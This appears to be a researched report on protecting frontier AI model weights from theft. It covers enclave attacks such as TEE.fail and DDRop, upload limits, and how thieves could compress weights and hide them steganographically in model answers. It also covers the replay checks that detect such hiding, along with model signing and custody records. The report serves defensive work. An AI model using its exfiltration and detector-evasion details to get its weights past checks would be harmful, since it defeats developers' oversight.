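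Companies already use enclaves to keep users' data private. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, treats Apple's Private Cloud Compute as the most advanced such system in use. It describes Google's equivalent as hard for outsiders to verify because the code is closed, and Anthropic's paper as an overview with nothing to deploy. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) provides code for private chat with a cloud model, but the code is an unaudited prototype for measuring delays.

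Adoption is less advanced for weights. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring enclaves into everyday serving, but that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is "substantial". For example, developers have trouble managing keys for large fleets of servers and investigating incidents inside an enclave built to keep everyone out.

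### TEE.fail

In October 2025 university researchers published an attack on attestation, which they named TEE.fail after "trusted execution environment", another term for a hardware enclave. The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5, both current server chips at the time. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the attacker also needs control of the operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes.

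The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still notice repetitions and sometimes work out a small secret from them. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers lacked this weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports a terabyte, which a large model needs.

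Chuang and colleagues broke both main guarantees of an enclave. On the Intel machine, which had every security update, they extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports, which let them forge reports for computers with no enclave running. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application without protection while it passed the checks. On the AMD machine, they extracted a secret signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a newer feature meant to hide encrypted memory from attackers.

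The forged reports are the greater danger to weights. A thief could extract a key from a server he owns, forge a report that the server is running the approved loader, and ask the key service for the weight key, without breaking into the developer's data centre to attach a device. He would still have to reach the key service and obtain the encrypted file, so restricting access to both remains worthwhile even when the encryption is sound.

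Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and AMD said it planned no mitigations. Intel had responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on systems with older memory. Intel (2025) described its memory encryption as giving "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and no protection against altered or outdated data. Both companies had published these limits years earlier. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include an enclave that resists physical attack, so a developer that relies on these processors alone does not meet those conditions.

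Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Its newer Xeons offer an integrity-checking mode, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. The more general remedy is for the key service to check which machine is requesting the key as well as what software it runs. Some enclave users now require proof that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. This should work for a frontier developer, which knows where its servers are, but the developer would again have to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians.

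The gap was still open a year later. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another cheap device, which makes some of the processor's writes to memory disappear. The processor later reads the old contents and cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, this allowed the researchers to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its attestation reports. The device could also interfere with AMD's SEV-SNP. It is compact, runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. An attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

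### Attacks that need no device

Physical attacks leave an enclave's main protection largely intact for cloud customers who trust the data centre's physical security, but some attacks published in 2026 undermine it. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. The hypervisor redirects data inside the processor during start-up, so that the start-up checks pass while critical memory protections remain unset. It can then read and change the protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

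*SKYFALL* is another attack on AMD processors, in which privileged software recovers protected data from traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. In April researchers reported that a malicious host could also infer sensitive data on Intel's TDX from how a protected virtual machine uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replied that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this.

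Leaks like these are often slow, which helps protect the weights but not the weight key. At one byte per second, a thief would need more than 25,000 years to extract 810 gigabytes of weights, but only 32 seconds to extract the key. An enclave should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

The connection between the key service and the enclave may also be vulnerable. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic may limit the damage, because it encrypts the weight key so that only the holder of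 the enclave's private key can read it. But the underlying problem resembles TEE.fail's, because the attestation report shows what software is running but not where.

Enclaves are still useful. An attacker who could once copy the weights with an administrator's password now needs a specialised exploit or a device in the right machine, which rules out many criminals and most casual insiders. Enclaves offer much less protection against a state, which can develop or buy such an exploit and bribe a technician.

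### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing the enclave with a *secure weight module* (SWM), at least for the most sensitive models. The SWM is a version of the purpose-built hardware that RAND calls for at SL5. An enclave on a standard server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only the few operations needed to run a model.

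Inside the chip, the weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once. Fixed pathways would lead from this memory to the computing circuits, with none to the area that holds questions and answers. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything outside its permitted operations. Because the chip would be much simpler than an ordinary processor, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it cannot release the weights.

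The SWM is based on the sealed devices that banks use, which contain fairly simple chips. An SWM has to enclose the equivalent of a whole GPU, along with its power supply and cooling. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that casings able to withstand attacks by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 per cent.

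A fixed design also carries a commercial risk. A chip built for today's transformer models might not run their successors, and a developer that had filled a data centre with such chips would have to choose between keeping their security and running its newest model. This may be one reason why the module is not on the experts' list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, although it is among their most important ones. Hardware enclaves are not on that list either.

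Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation. Its interface could reveal less in each answer, for example by withholding the model's step-by-step reasoning or adding a little noise, but this would make the model less useful to honest customers. Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a quicker way to get similar protection. The barrier goes around a whole purpose-built facility, which has strict internal divisions and links that can physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says such data centres can be built today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response.

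### Scrambling the layout

*CloakLM* requires no new hardware. It starts from the premise that serving software places weights in GPU memory in long, continuous and predictable stretches, so a thief who obtains a raw copy of the memory can work out which numbers belong to which part of the model. The method, which takes about 300 lines of code, shuffles the order of the model's layers, scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte pages, and fills the link between CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

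The researchers tested the defence on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. They copied the GPU's memory using a known attack, then tried to reassemble the model by testing different orders of its pieces until one gave a known correct answer. They could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without the defence, but not even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The defence's extra traffic also lengthened the copying of 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still fast enough for a thief if nobody is monitoring the system.

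The shuffling had no measurable effect on the speed of answers when done about once every thousand steps. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest. If that trend continued, a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would take almost eight minutes longer to load.

The evidence that the defence works against the second attack, spying on the link between CPU and GPU, is weaker. The researchers simulated the spying device in software, and they tested the defence on a small network of the type used for images, which sorted inputs into two classes. The defence reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

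Both tests used attacks that assume the weights are stored in order. The scattered pages are still unencrypted, and each holds about a million weights at two bytes apiece. A thief might reorder them by looking for statistical similarities between pages, or by comparing them with a publicly available earlier model from the same developer. *CloakLM* did not test this, and its stated aim is to make theft more costly rather than impossible. It would count as a success if reassembling a stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one. The experiments show that one simple attack did not succeed within eight hours, which is far from enough to establish that.

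The two proposals also defend against different attackers. *CloakLM* assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, and anyone who controls them can read the map of where each page went. It could usefully supplement an enclave, whose weak point is the GPU's unencrypted memory, but it cannot replace one on a server whose operator the developer distrusts. An SWM is meant to withstand both a hostile operator and an attacker who has the device in a laboratory, but nobody can buy one yet.

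## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

Someone who can read the weights in a server's memory still has to get them out of the building. Karvonen (2024) pointed out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave in only two ways: on a physical object such as a hard drive, or through the data centre's internet connection. A limit on outbound data slows the second route. It works because a server that answers questions in text normally needs to send out little data. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as about 330 million answers.

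Greenblatt (2024) made an early, detailed case for such limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In the best case, a developer could cap total uploads so tightly that even a thief with complete control of the servers could not send out the weights, without customers noticing the cap. The cap is fairly simple to enforce because the equipment only has to count bits, not recognise an attack. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance of achieving this best case cheaply, and a 60 per cent chance that upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

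### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a file equals its size divided by the permitted outbound rate. A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes about 22 hours. A thief who first compresses the file tenfold needs only 2.2 hours.

| Permitted outbound rate | 1 terabyte | The same file compressed tenfold |
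|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

The limit has to apply to all the servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who takes over 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of one megabit per second, the thief could send out a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes.

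A limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices. Suppose the security team always detects and stops a theft within 12 hours. At 100 megabits per second, a thief copying the uncompressed file would have 54 per cent of it by then, but a thief copying the compressed file would have finished almost ten hours earlier. In practice, detection is partly luck. If the team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing in any given hour, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.95²²·², or about 32 per cent, for the full file and 0.95²·², or 89 per cent, for the compressed one. Cutting the limit to 10 megabits per second would reduce the second figure to 32 per cent.

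### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Many follow established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic calls its "egress bandwidth controls" experimental and more unusual.

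The controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. They also help security systems detect unusual bandwidth use that suggests a theft and block the traffic. Anthropic called this first version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time until copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the accompanying announcement, adds that the work had already required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection of attacks. Neither document gives the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long copying Claude's weights would take.

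In February 2026, Anthropic listed the controls first among ten notable protections for its weights, but claimed only that they made copying "multi-terabyte" files slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists them, though the undisclosed caveats mentioned earlier may apply to them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reported a later and stricter measure than a rate limit. The company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only through connections that someone has permitted. A rate limit would still let any program send data out slowly. The change was part of a company-wide effort that began in April, during which Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

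Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

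### How low the limit can go

A developer cannot set the limit below what its customers need. Rinberg (2026) estimated in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day, and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit just high enough for that traffic, about 93 megabits per second, would delay a thief by roughly a day. One reader objected that a thief who used the whole allowance would make every customer's request fail for 24 hours, which someone would surely notice, and Rinberg agreed. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only part of the allowance, so the theft takes longer. But the limit also has to leave room for busy periods, and a thief can use that spare capacity the rest of the time.

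Greenblatt expected models to grow large enough to make the problem easier. He imagined a future model that takes up 100 terabytes and writes a short book for every person on Earth. With very good compression, the 8 billion books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had turned to smaller models. Newer models partly offset this change, because much of what they generate is reasoning that developers need not send to the user.

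Compressing the answers would allow a tighter limit. A small, less sensitive model outside the barrier can help decompress them. Rinberg and his co-workers compressed chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size without losing a word, and to about 9 per cent with models specialised by topic. At 9 per cent, the limit could be tightened so that stealing weights that would have taken one day to send out would take about 11. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced text from maths and coding tests to about 3 per cent, but the customer then gets a different text.

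Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model attempts a problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions and revises its answer. On harder tests the method closed only 7 to 38 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, and Rinberg does not consider it ready for use.

### Compressing the weights

A thief can use compression too. Developers who compress a model for everyday use need it to run efficiently afterwards, but a thief can accept a badly degraded copy and repair it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, retrained them, and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

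| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold compression with minimal loss. They base this on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, where the ratio is closer to 14. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, against a billion for the smaller one, so a thief who retrained it on more might recover more of the lost performance.

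The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. That figure is based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. The researchers did not fully test whether the restored model still worked, so the result is weak evidence for compression on that scale.

These ratios are relative to 16 bits per weight. The weights in the one-terabyte example already use 8 bits each, so compressing them to 1.15 bits would be only a sevenfold reduction, cutting the copying time from 22 to about 3.2 hours. Tenfold compression would leave 0.8 bits per weight. Judging by the smaller model's results, that would probably lower scores by 2 to 8 points. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, which is hundreds of times larger.

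### A model of the theft

Brown and colleagues also calculated what compression would do for a thief who controls the servers but has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers. The thief opens many fake accounts and collects a little of the model through each. The time needed in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

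The paper's example is a model roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The paper assumes at most 200,000 fake accounts, hidden data in at most a tenth of the output, 32-fold compression and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. Putting the highest of these values into the formula gives the following results.

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with compression | Chance of success |
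|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

If a service sends only text, compressing the weights can make an otherwise hopeless theft likely to succeed. A service that sends video has to allow so much outgoing data that a thief hardly needs compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out the finished images, sound and video, so that the language model's servers could have a much lower limit.

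The thief's chance of success depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. With a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, the defender would take almost three years on average to notice. Raising that to 1 per cent cuts the chance of stealing the compressed model through text from 83 to 15 per cent. The formula also uses the same detection rate however fast the thief works, and leaves out the computing needed to compress the model on the victim's own servers, which might attract attention.

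Two of the defences the researchers tested did little. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, was meant to stop pieces stolen at different times from fitting together. A thief can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically, though reassembling a whole model proved harder than recovering one layer. The researchers preferred watermarking the weights, which takes few resources but does not slow a theft.

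### Checking the answers

Hiding data in ordinary text is called *steganography*. For example, a compromised server might choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Karvonen's filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a careful thief can evade the filter by choosing only natural words.

Rinberg and colleagues check how the model chose its words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the *seed*. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should pick the same tokens. The developer can therefore log every answer with its seed and have a trusted, isolated server replay a random sample. A thief who changes tokens to carry data produces mismatches. Honest servers also produce a few, because chips round numbers slightly differently from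 one run to the next, so a thief could disguise some changed tokens as rounding differences.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, that lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. The paper puts the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent in one place and at 0.01 per cent in another, a large difference for a company with millions of users. The result also assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server, predict which answers it will check, or get the weights out another way.

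*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) identifies a practical problem in the 2025 paper, which did not specify how to combine warnings over time. An alarm triggered by the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous went off for nearly every series of honest answers and missed every theft by an attacker who did not know the seeds. The 2026 detector adds up weak evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, provided that traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up. It caught all of those thefts, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms.

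An attacker who knows the seeds is harder to catch, because he can limit his changes to tokens on which honest servers might also disagree. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector caught no such theft within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about three years even if every answer in OpenAI's estimated daily traffic carried hidden data and reached the thief. Tenfold compression would cut this to three and a half months. But he could leak a 32-byte encryption key in only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

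Anthropic has begun to apply this work to real systems. Keri Warr, who works there, contributed to both papers. By October 2026 the company had a prototype that checked that answers to real requests came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, and the signing exposed one rare, harmless fault.

### Exceptions and hard drives

The developer also has legitimate reasons to send out the whole weights file, such as delivering a new model to the data centres that will serve it. A limit low enough to stop a thief would delay these transfers by days, so the developer needs a faster route for the data it wants to protect. It can restrict that route to known destinations and encrypt the file, but an attacker who gains control of the route is not slowed by the limit. Anthropic's two-person approvals for access to the weights require a stated reason and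 expire automatically.

Staff need exceptions for other work as well, such as moving training data or test results. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining tasks. A single forgotten exception that allowed an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, on top of the permitted 100 megabits per second, would cut the time to copy a terabyte from 22 hours to about two.

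Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt lists other remaining routes, including smuggling by staff, drilling through the walls, and hiding a small robot in the building during construction. He still considered it a big win to force thieves to use such methods, since a hacker abroad would need someone on site. The developer then has to search people, track drives and destroy old ones. Anthropic's isolated prototypes did not focus on comparable physical security, and the company added data-centre security to its goals in October 2026.

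An attacker who cannot remove the weights may still be able to run the model on the developer's own machines without the usual monitoring. Greenblatt thought this considerably less bad than losing the weights, because the developer can stop it once someone notices, but it could still cause serious harm. A limit on outbound data barely hinders this attack, since the attacker needs to send out only the model's answers, which are far smaller than the weights.

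## Signatures and custody records for model files

Even with tight limits on outbound data, a developer often has to copy its weights to data centres, backups and test clusters. Custody records help it keep track of where all the copies are, and digital signatures help it check that each is still the file that came out of training. Neither prevents copying, so it is not obvious why a weight security standard should include them.

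### Signing a whole model

A model is usually stored as a folder of files. The folder contains the weights, split into many pieces, along with settings that describe how the layers fit together and the table used to turn text into tokens. If the developer signs each file separately, an attacker can combine genuine files from two versions of the model, and every signature will still be valid.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format in June 2025 that avoids this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program calculates a hash of every file, lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*, and signs the manifest with the developer's private key. One signature therefore covers all the files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so a developer can sign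 a model in any format without changing the model.

Hashing the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take almost seven minutes at two gigabytes per second, a plausible speed for one processor core. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors work at companies such as Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, points out in its guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that hashing each file separately lets a computer process many files at once and lets a customer who needs only some of the files check only those.

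Suppose a developer sends a small model of five files to a cloud company, and someone with access to the storage in between alters one of the weight files to add a hidden behaviour. The cloud company's software first checks the signature on the manifest, which is genuine. It then hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. (The hashes here are invented and shortened.)

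| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file received |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 41d0 | 41d0 |
| Token table | b7e2 | b7e2 |
| Weights, part 1 | 09ac | 09ac |
| Weights, part 2 | e35f | 5c18 |
| Weights, part 3 | 77b4 | 77b4 |

Part 2 does not match, so the check fails and the software should refuse to load the model. The attacker could change the hash in the manifest to 5c18, but the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. If he signed the new manifest with his own key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong person. That would fool a customer who checks only whether a signature is valid. The OMS tool supports several kinds of signature, and for Sigstore signatures it therefore asks the person verifying to specify whose signature it should be.

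The attacker could also delete the signature and hope that the cloud company accepts unsigned models. Or he could send an older version that the developer had signed, perhaps one with a known weakness, and every hash would match. The company therefore has to refuse unsigned files and keep its own list of current versions. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model is true only for customers who insist on a signature and check it properly.

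CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and release, and the developer would then sign the altered version. Ideally, the customer should check the files again just before loading them into memory, because they may have changed on disk since they arrived.

### Signing without a permanent key

Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign doctored models in the developer's name. A developer that uses OMS can manage its own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF supports.

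With Sigstore, an engineer or an automated release program logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. The signing computer creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The computer signs the manifest and discards the private key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, so people can confirm years later that it happened while the certificate was valid.

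A thief can't steal a key that no longer exists, but he can still take over the account and sign files in its owner's name. The owner may notice if she monitors the public log for signatures she did not make.

CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as an example of what a leaked key can lead to. This is a poor example, because the intruders altered the software before the company signed it with its own key, so short-lived keys would not have helped. The attack is a better argument for protecting the systems that produce a file before anyone signs it.

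The public log also reveals some information. The published record for agentrust-io's *Agent Manifest SDK*, a software package, includes the file's name and hash, its entry number in the Sigstore log (1,723,088,850), and the code repository it came from, even though the repository was marked private. Competitors might learn from a frontier model's entry that a company had finished a model, but they could not recover the weights from the hash. OMS also works with a private Sigstore service, which avoids this disclosure but prevents outsiders from monitoring the log.

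### Who signs, and how much

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model of its own that it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI's guide, which calls NGC the first major model hub to do this at scale. Nvidia helped to design OMS and one of its employees helped to edit the guide, so the guide's description of the change as "seamless" is not independent. The guide also does not report how many customers check the signatures. Nvidia distributes these models to customers, who mainly need protection from doctored copies, so the example provides little evidence about how developers handle weights they want to keep secret.

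CoSAI divides adoption into three maturity levels. At level 1, the developer signs the model as a sealed package, so a bank that downloads it can check who made it and that nobody has altered it since. At level 2, the signature also links to the signatures of the models and other components used to build it. If someone later finds a backdoor in one of those original models, the bank can trace which of its own models descend from it. Level 3 adds signed details of the training, tests and compliance with regulations, which the bank's software uses to accept or reject models automatically. OMS mainly provides level 1. Its format has space for further details, but support for them was still to come when OpenSSF announced it.

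None of this is compulsory. CoSAI writes that developers "must" sign every model they produce, but the organisation that hosts the coalition published the guide outside its formal standards process, so the requirement is not binding. In March 2026, Sharif proposed a broader scheme that would cover training data and each of a model's answers as well as the weights. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

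The draft also covers models with weights rounded to save space, which need new signatures because rounding changes the files. Sharif cites research in which attacks on rounded models succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time while the models passed standard security checks. If the company that rounds the weights misses such an attack, it will sign the poisoned model, and the signature will pass every later check.

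### Binding claims to a file

A customer may also want to know how a developer trained a model and what tests it passed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers provide this information in signed statements, each containing the model's hash. A training statement would cover the datasets, code, software versions, settings, chips and logs. A release statement would cover the file format, any code inside the files, the results of malware scans and the permissions the model needs. The hash prevents anyone from passing off one model's clean scan report as another's.

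Some details, such as the training settings, would appear only as hashes. A developer could then keep them secret and still prove later what they were. The developer would have to add random data before hashing, or a competitor could guess likely settings, hash them and see whether the results match.

The statements would go to a *promotion gate*, a program that controls which models enter a company's trusted systems and can allow, quarantine or block each one. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate scans the files, finds too little evidence to trust them, and quarantines the model with a note of what is missing. If the company also has tools that load the model in isolation and they detect suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected attempts to contact the internet, the gate can block the model.

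The gate's design is reasonable, but Tan and colleagues have not yet tested it. They plan to try it on malicious software packages, malicious files from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of steps in these attacks that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100 per cent, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless models matters just as much. They also intend to measure delays and how often staff make exceptions.

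A signed statement can also be false. CoSAI relies on customers to trust a developer less after catching it in a false claim. This should work for a claim about a test score, because customers can run the test themselves, but it works less well for a claim about training data they will never see.

### What a custody record should contain

UNTP's *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, a draft specification, covers custody records for physical goods in supply chains. Model weights seem to have no agreed equivalent, but an investigator would need at least six facts about each copy. The examples here continue the case of the engineer who copied a model to a test cluster on 3 March.

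| Fact | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The engineer, on test cluster 2 | Shows whom to question and which machines to examine |
| Copy | Copy 17, with its hash | Links the copy to a particular version of the model |
| Purpose | Testing a new safety filter | Exposes use beyond what the work required |
| Approver | Her manager and a security officer | Lets investigators check that the request was genuine |
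| Time | 3 March, 14:05 to 14:40 | Allows comparison with network and door records |
| Deletion | 10 March, confirmed by the storage system | Helps rule the copy out of later leaks |

Deletion is the hardest of these to establish, because a storage system can confirm that it erased a file, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. If the developer encrypts each copy with a separate key, it can destroy the key along with the file. Any forgotten backups of the encrypted copy are then useless unless someone saved the key or the decrypted weights.

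The record also needs protection, because a thief could use it to find every copy. It should not contain the keys. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities*, a list of conditions for running models in hardware enclaves, calls for logs of attestation and key release that leave out weights, keys and customers' data.

An intruder who gets into the log may try to remove his own entry. To expose this, the logging program can include in each entry a hash of the one before, which forms a *hash chain*:

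Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the intruder changes entry 400. Its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 401, so he has to recalculate every hash from there to the end, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore helps only if someone outside his reach has a copy of a later hash, which will not match the recalculated one. The developer can give the latest hash to an auditor or publish it, since it reveals nothing about the entries. If the developer does this every hour, an intruder has at most an hour to alter a new entry without leaving evidence.

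Sigstore's public log uses a branching version of this idea, called a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The log's operator needs only about 31 hashes, which fit into a kilobyte, to prove that a log of 1.7 billion entries includes a particular one.

### Why two people should approve a copy

With a single approver, one bribed employee or stolen account is enough to authorise a copy. If 50 people can approve copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of being bribed or hacked, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The chance that it happens to at least two is about 9 per cent. With ten approvers, the two figures fall to about 10 per cent and 0.4 per cent, so requiring a second signature and having few approvers both help a great deal.

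These figures hold only if failures are independent, but an attacker who breaks into the login system may gain access to every account at once. The rule also adds little protection if the second person approves everything without reading it.

Anthropic already requires two approvals for access to its weights, but a developer that enforces such a rule only through software has to worry about administrators who can change the software. One answer is to split the encryption key so that no single person has it. A common method, Shamir's secret sharing, treats the key as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the key is 7, the line might be y = 7 + 3x. One person receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and another (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One person alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point can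 cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.)

*EigenAI* (2026) describes an AI service whose results outsiders can verify. The service protects users' requests and the model's answers with a key split among several machines, each of which releases its share only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The enclave assembles the key, uses it and erases it. A developer could probably protect weights in a similar way, with people or departments holding the shares, but an attacker who broke into the enclave while the key was assembled would still get the whole key.

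### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Custody is harder to maintain once the weights leave the developer's servers. Some customers want to run frontier models on machines they control, for example to keep data within a country's borders, and a contract cannot physically stop them from copying the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems inside hardware enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) to address this problem. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the WCM.

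WCM is a vendor's proposal, still in developer preview, so calling it a "standard" overstates its status. The vendor, OPAQUE, stands to gain if more companies adopt enclaves. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, gives more detail and is fairly open about the limits.

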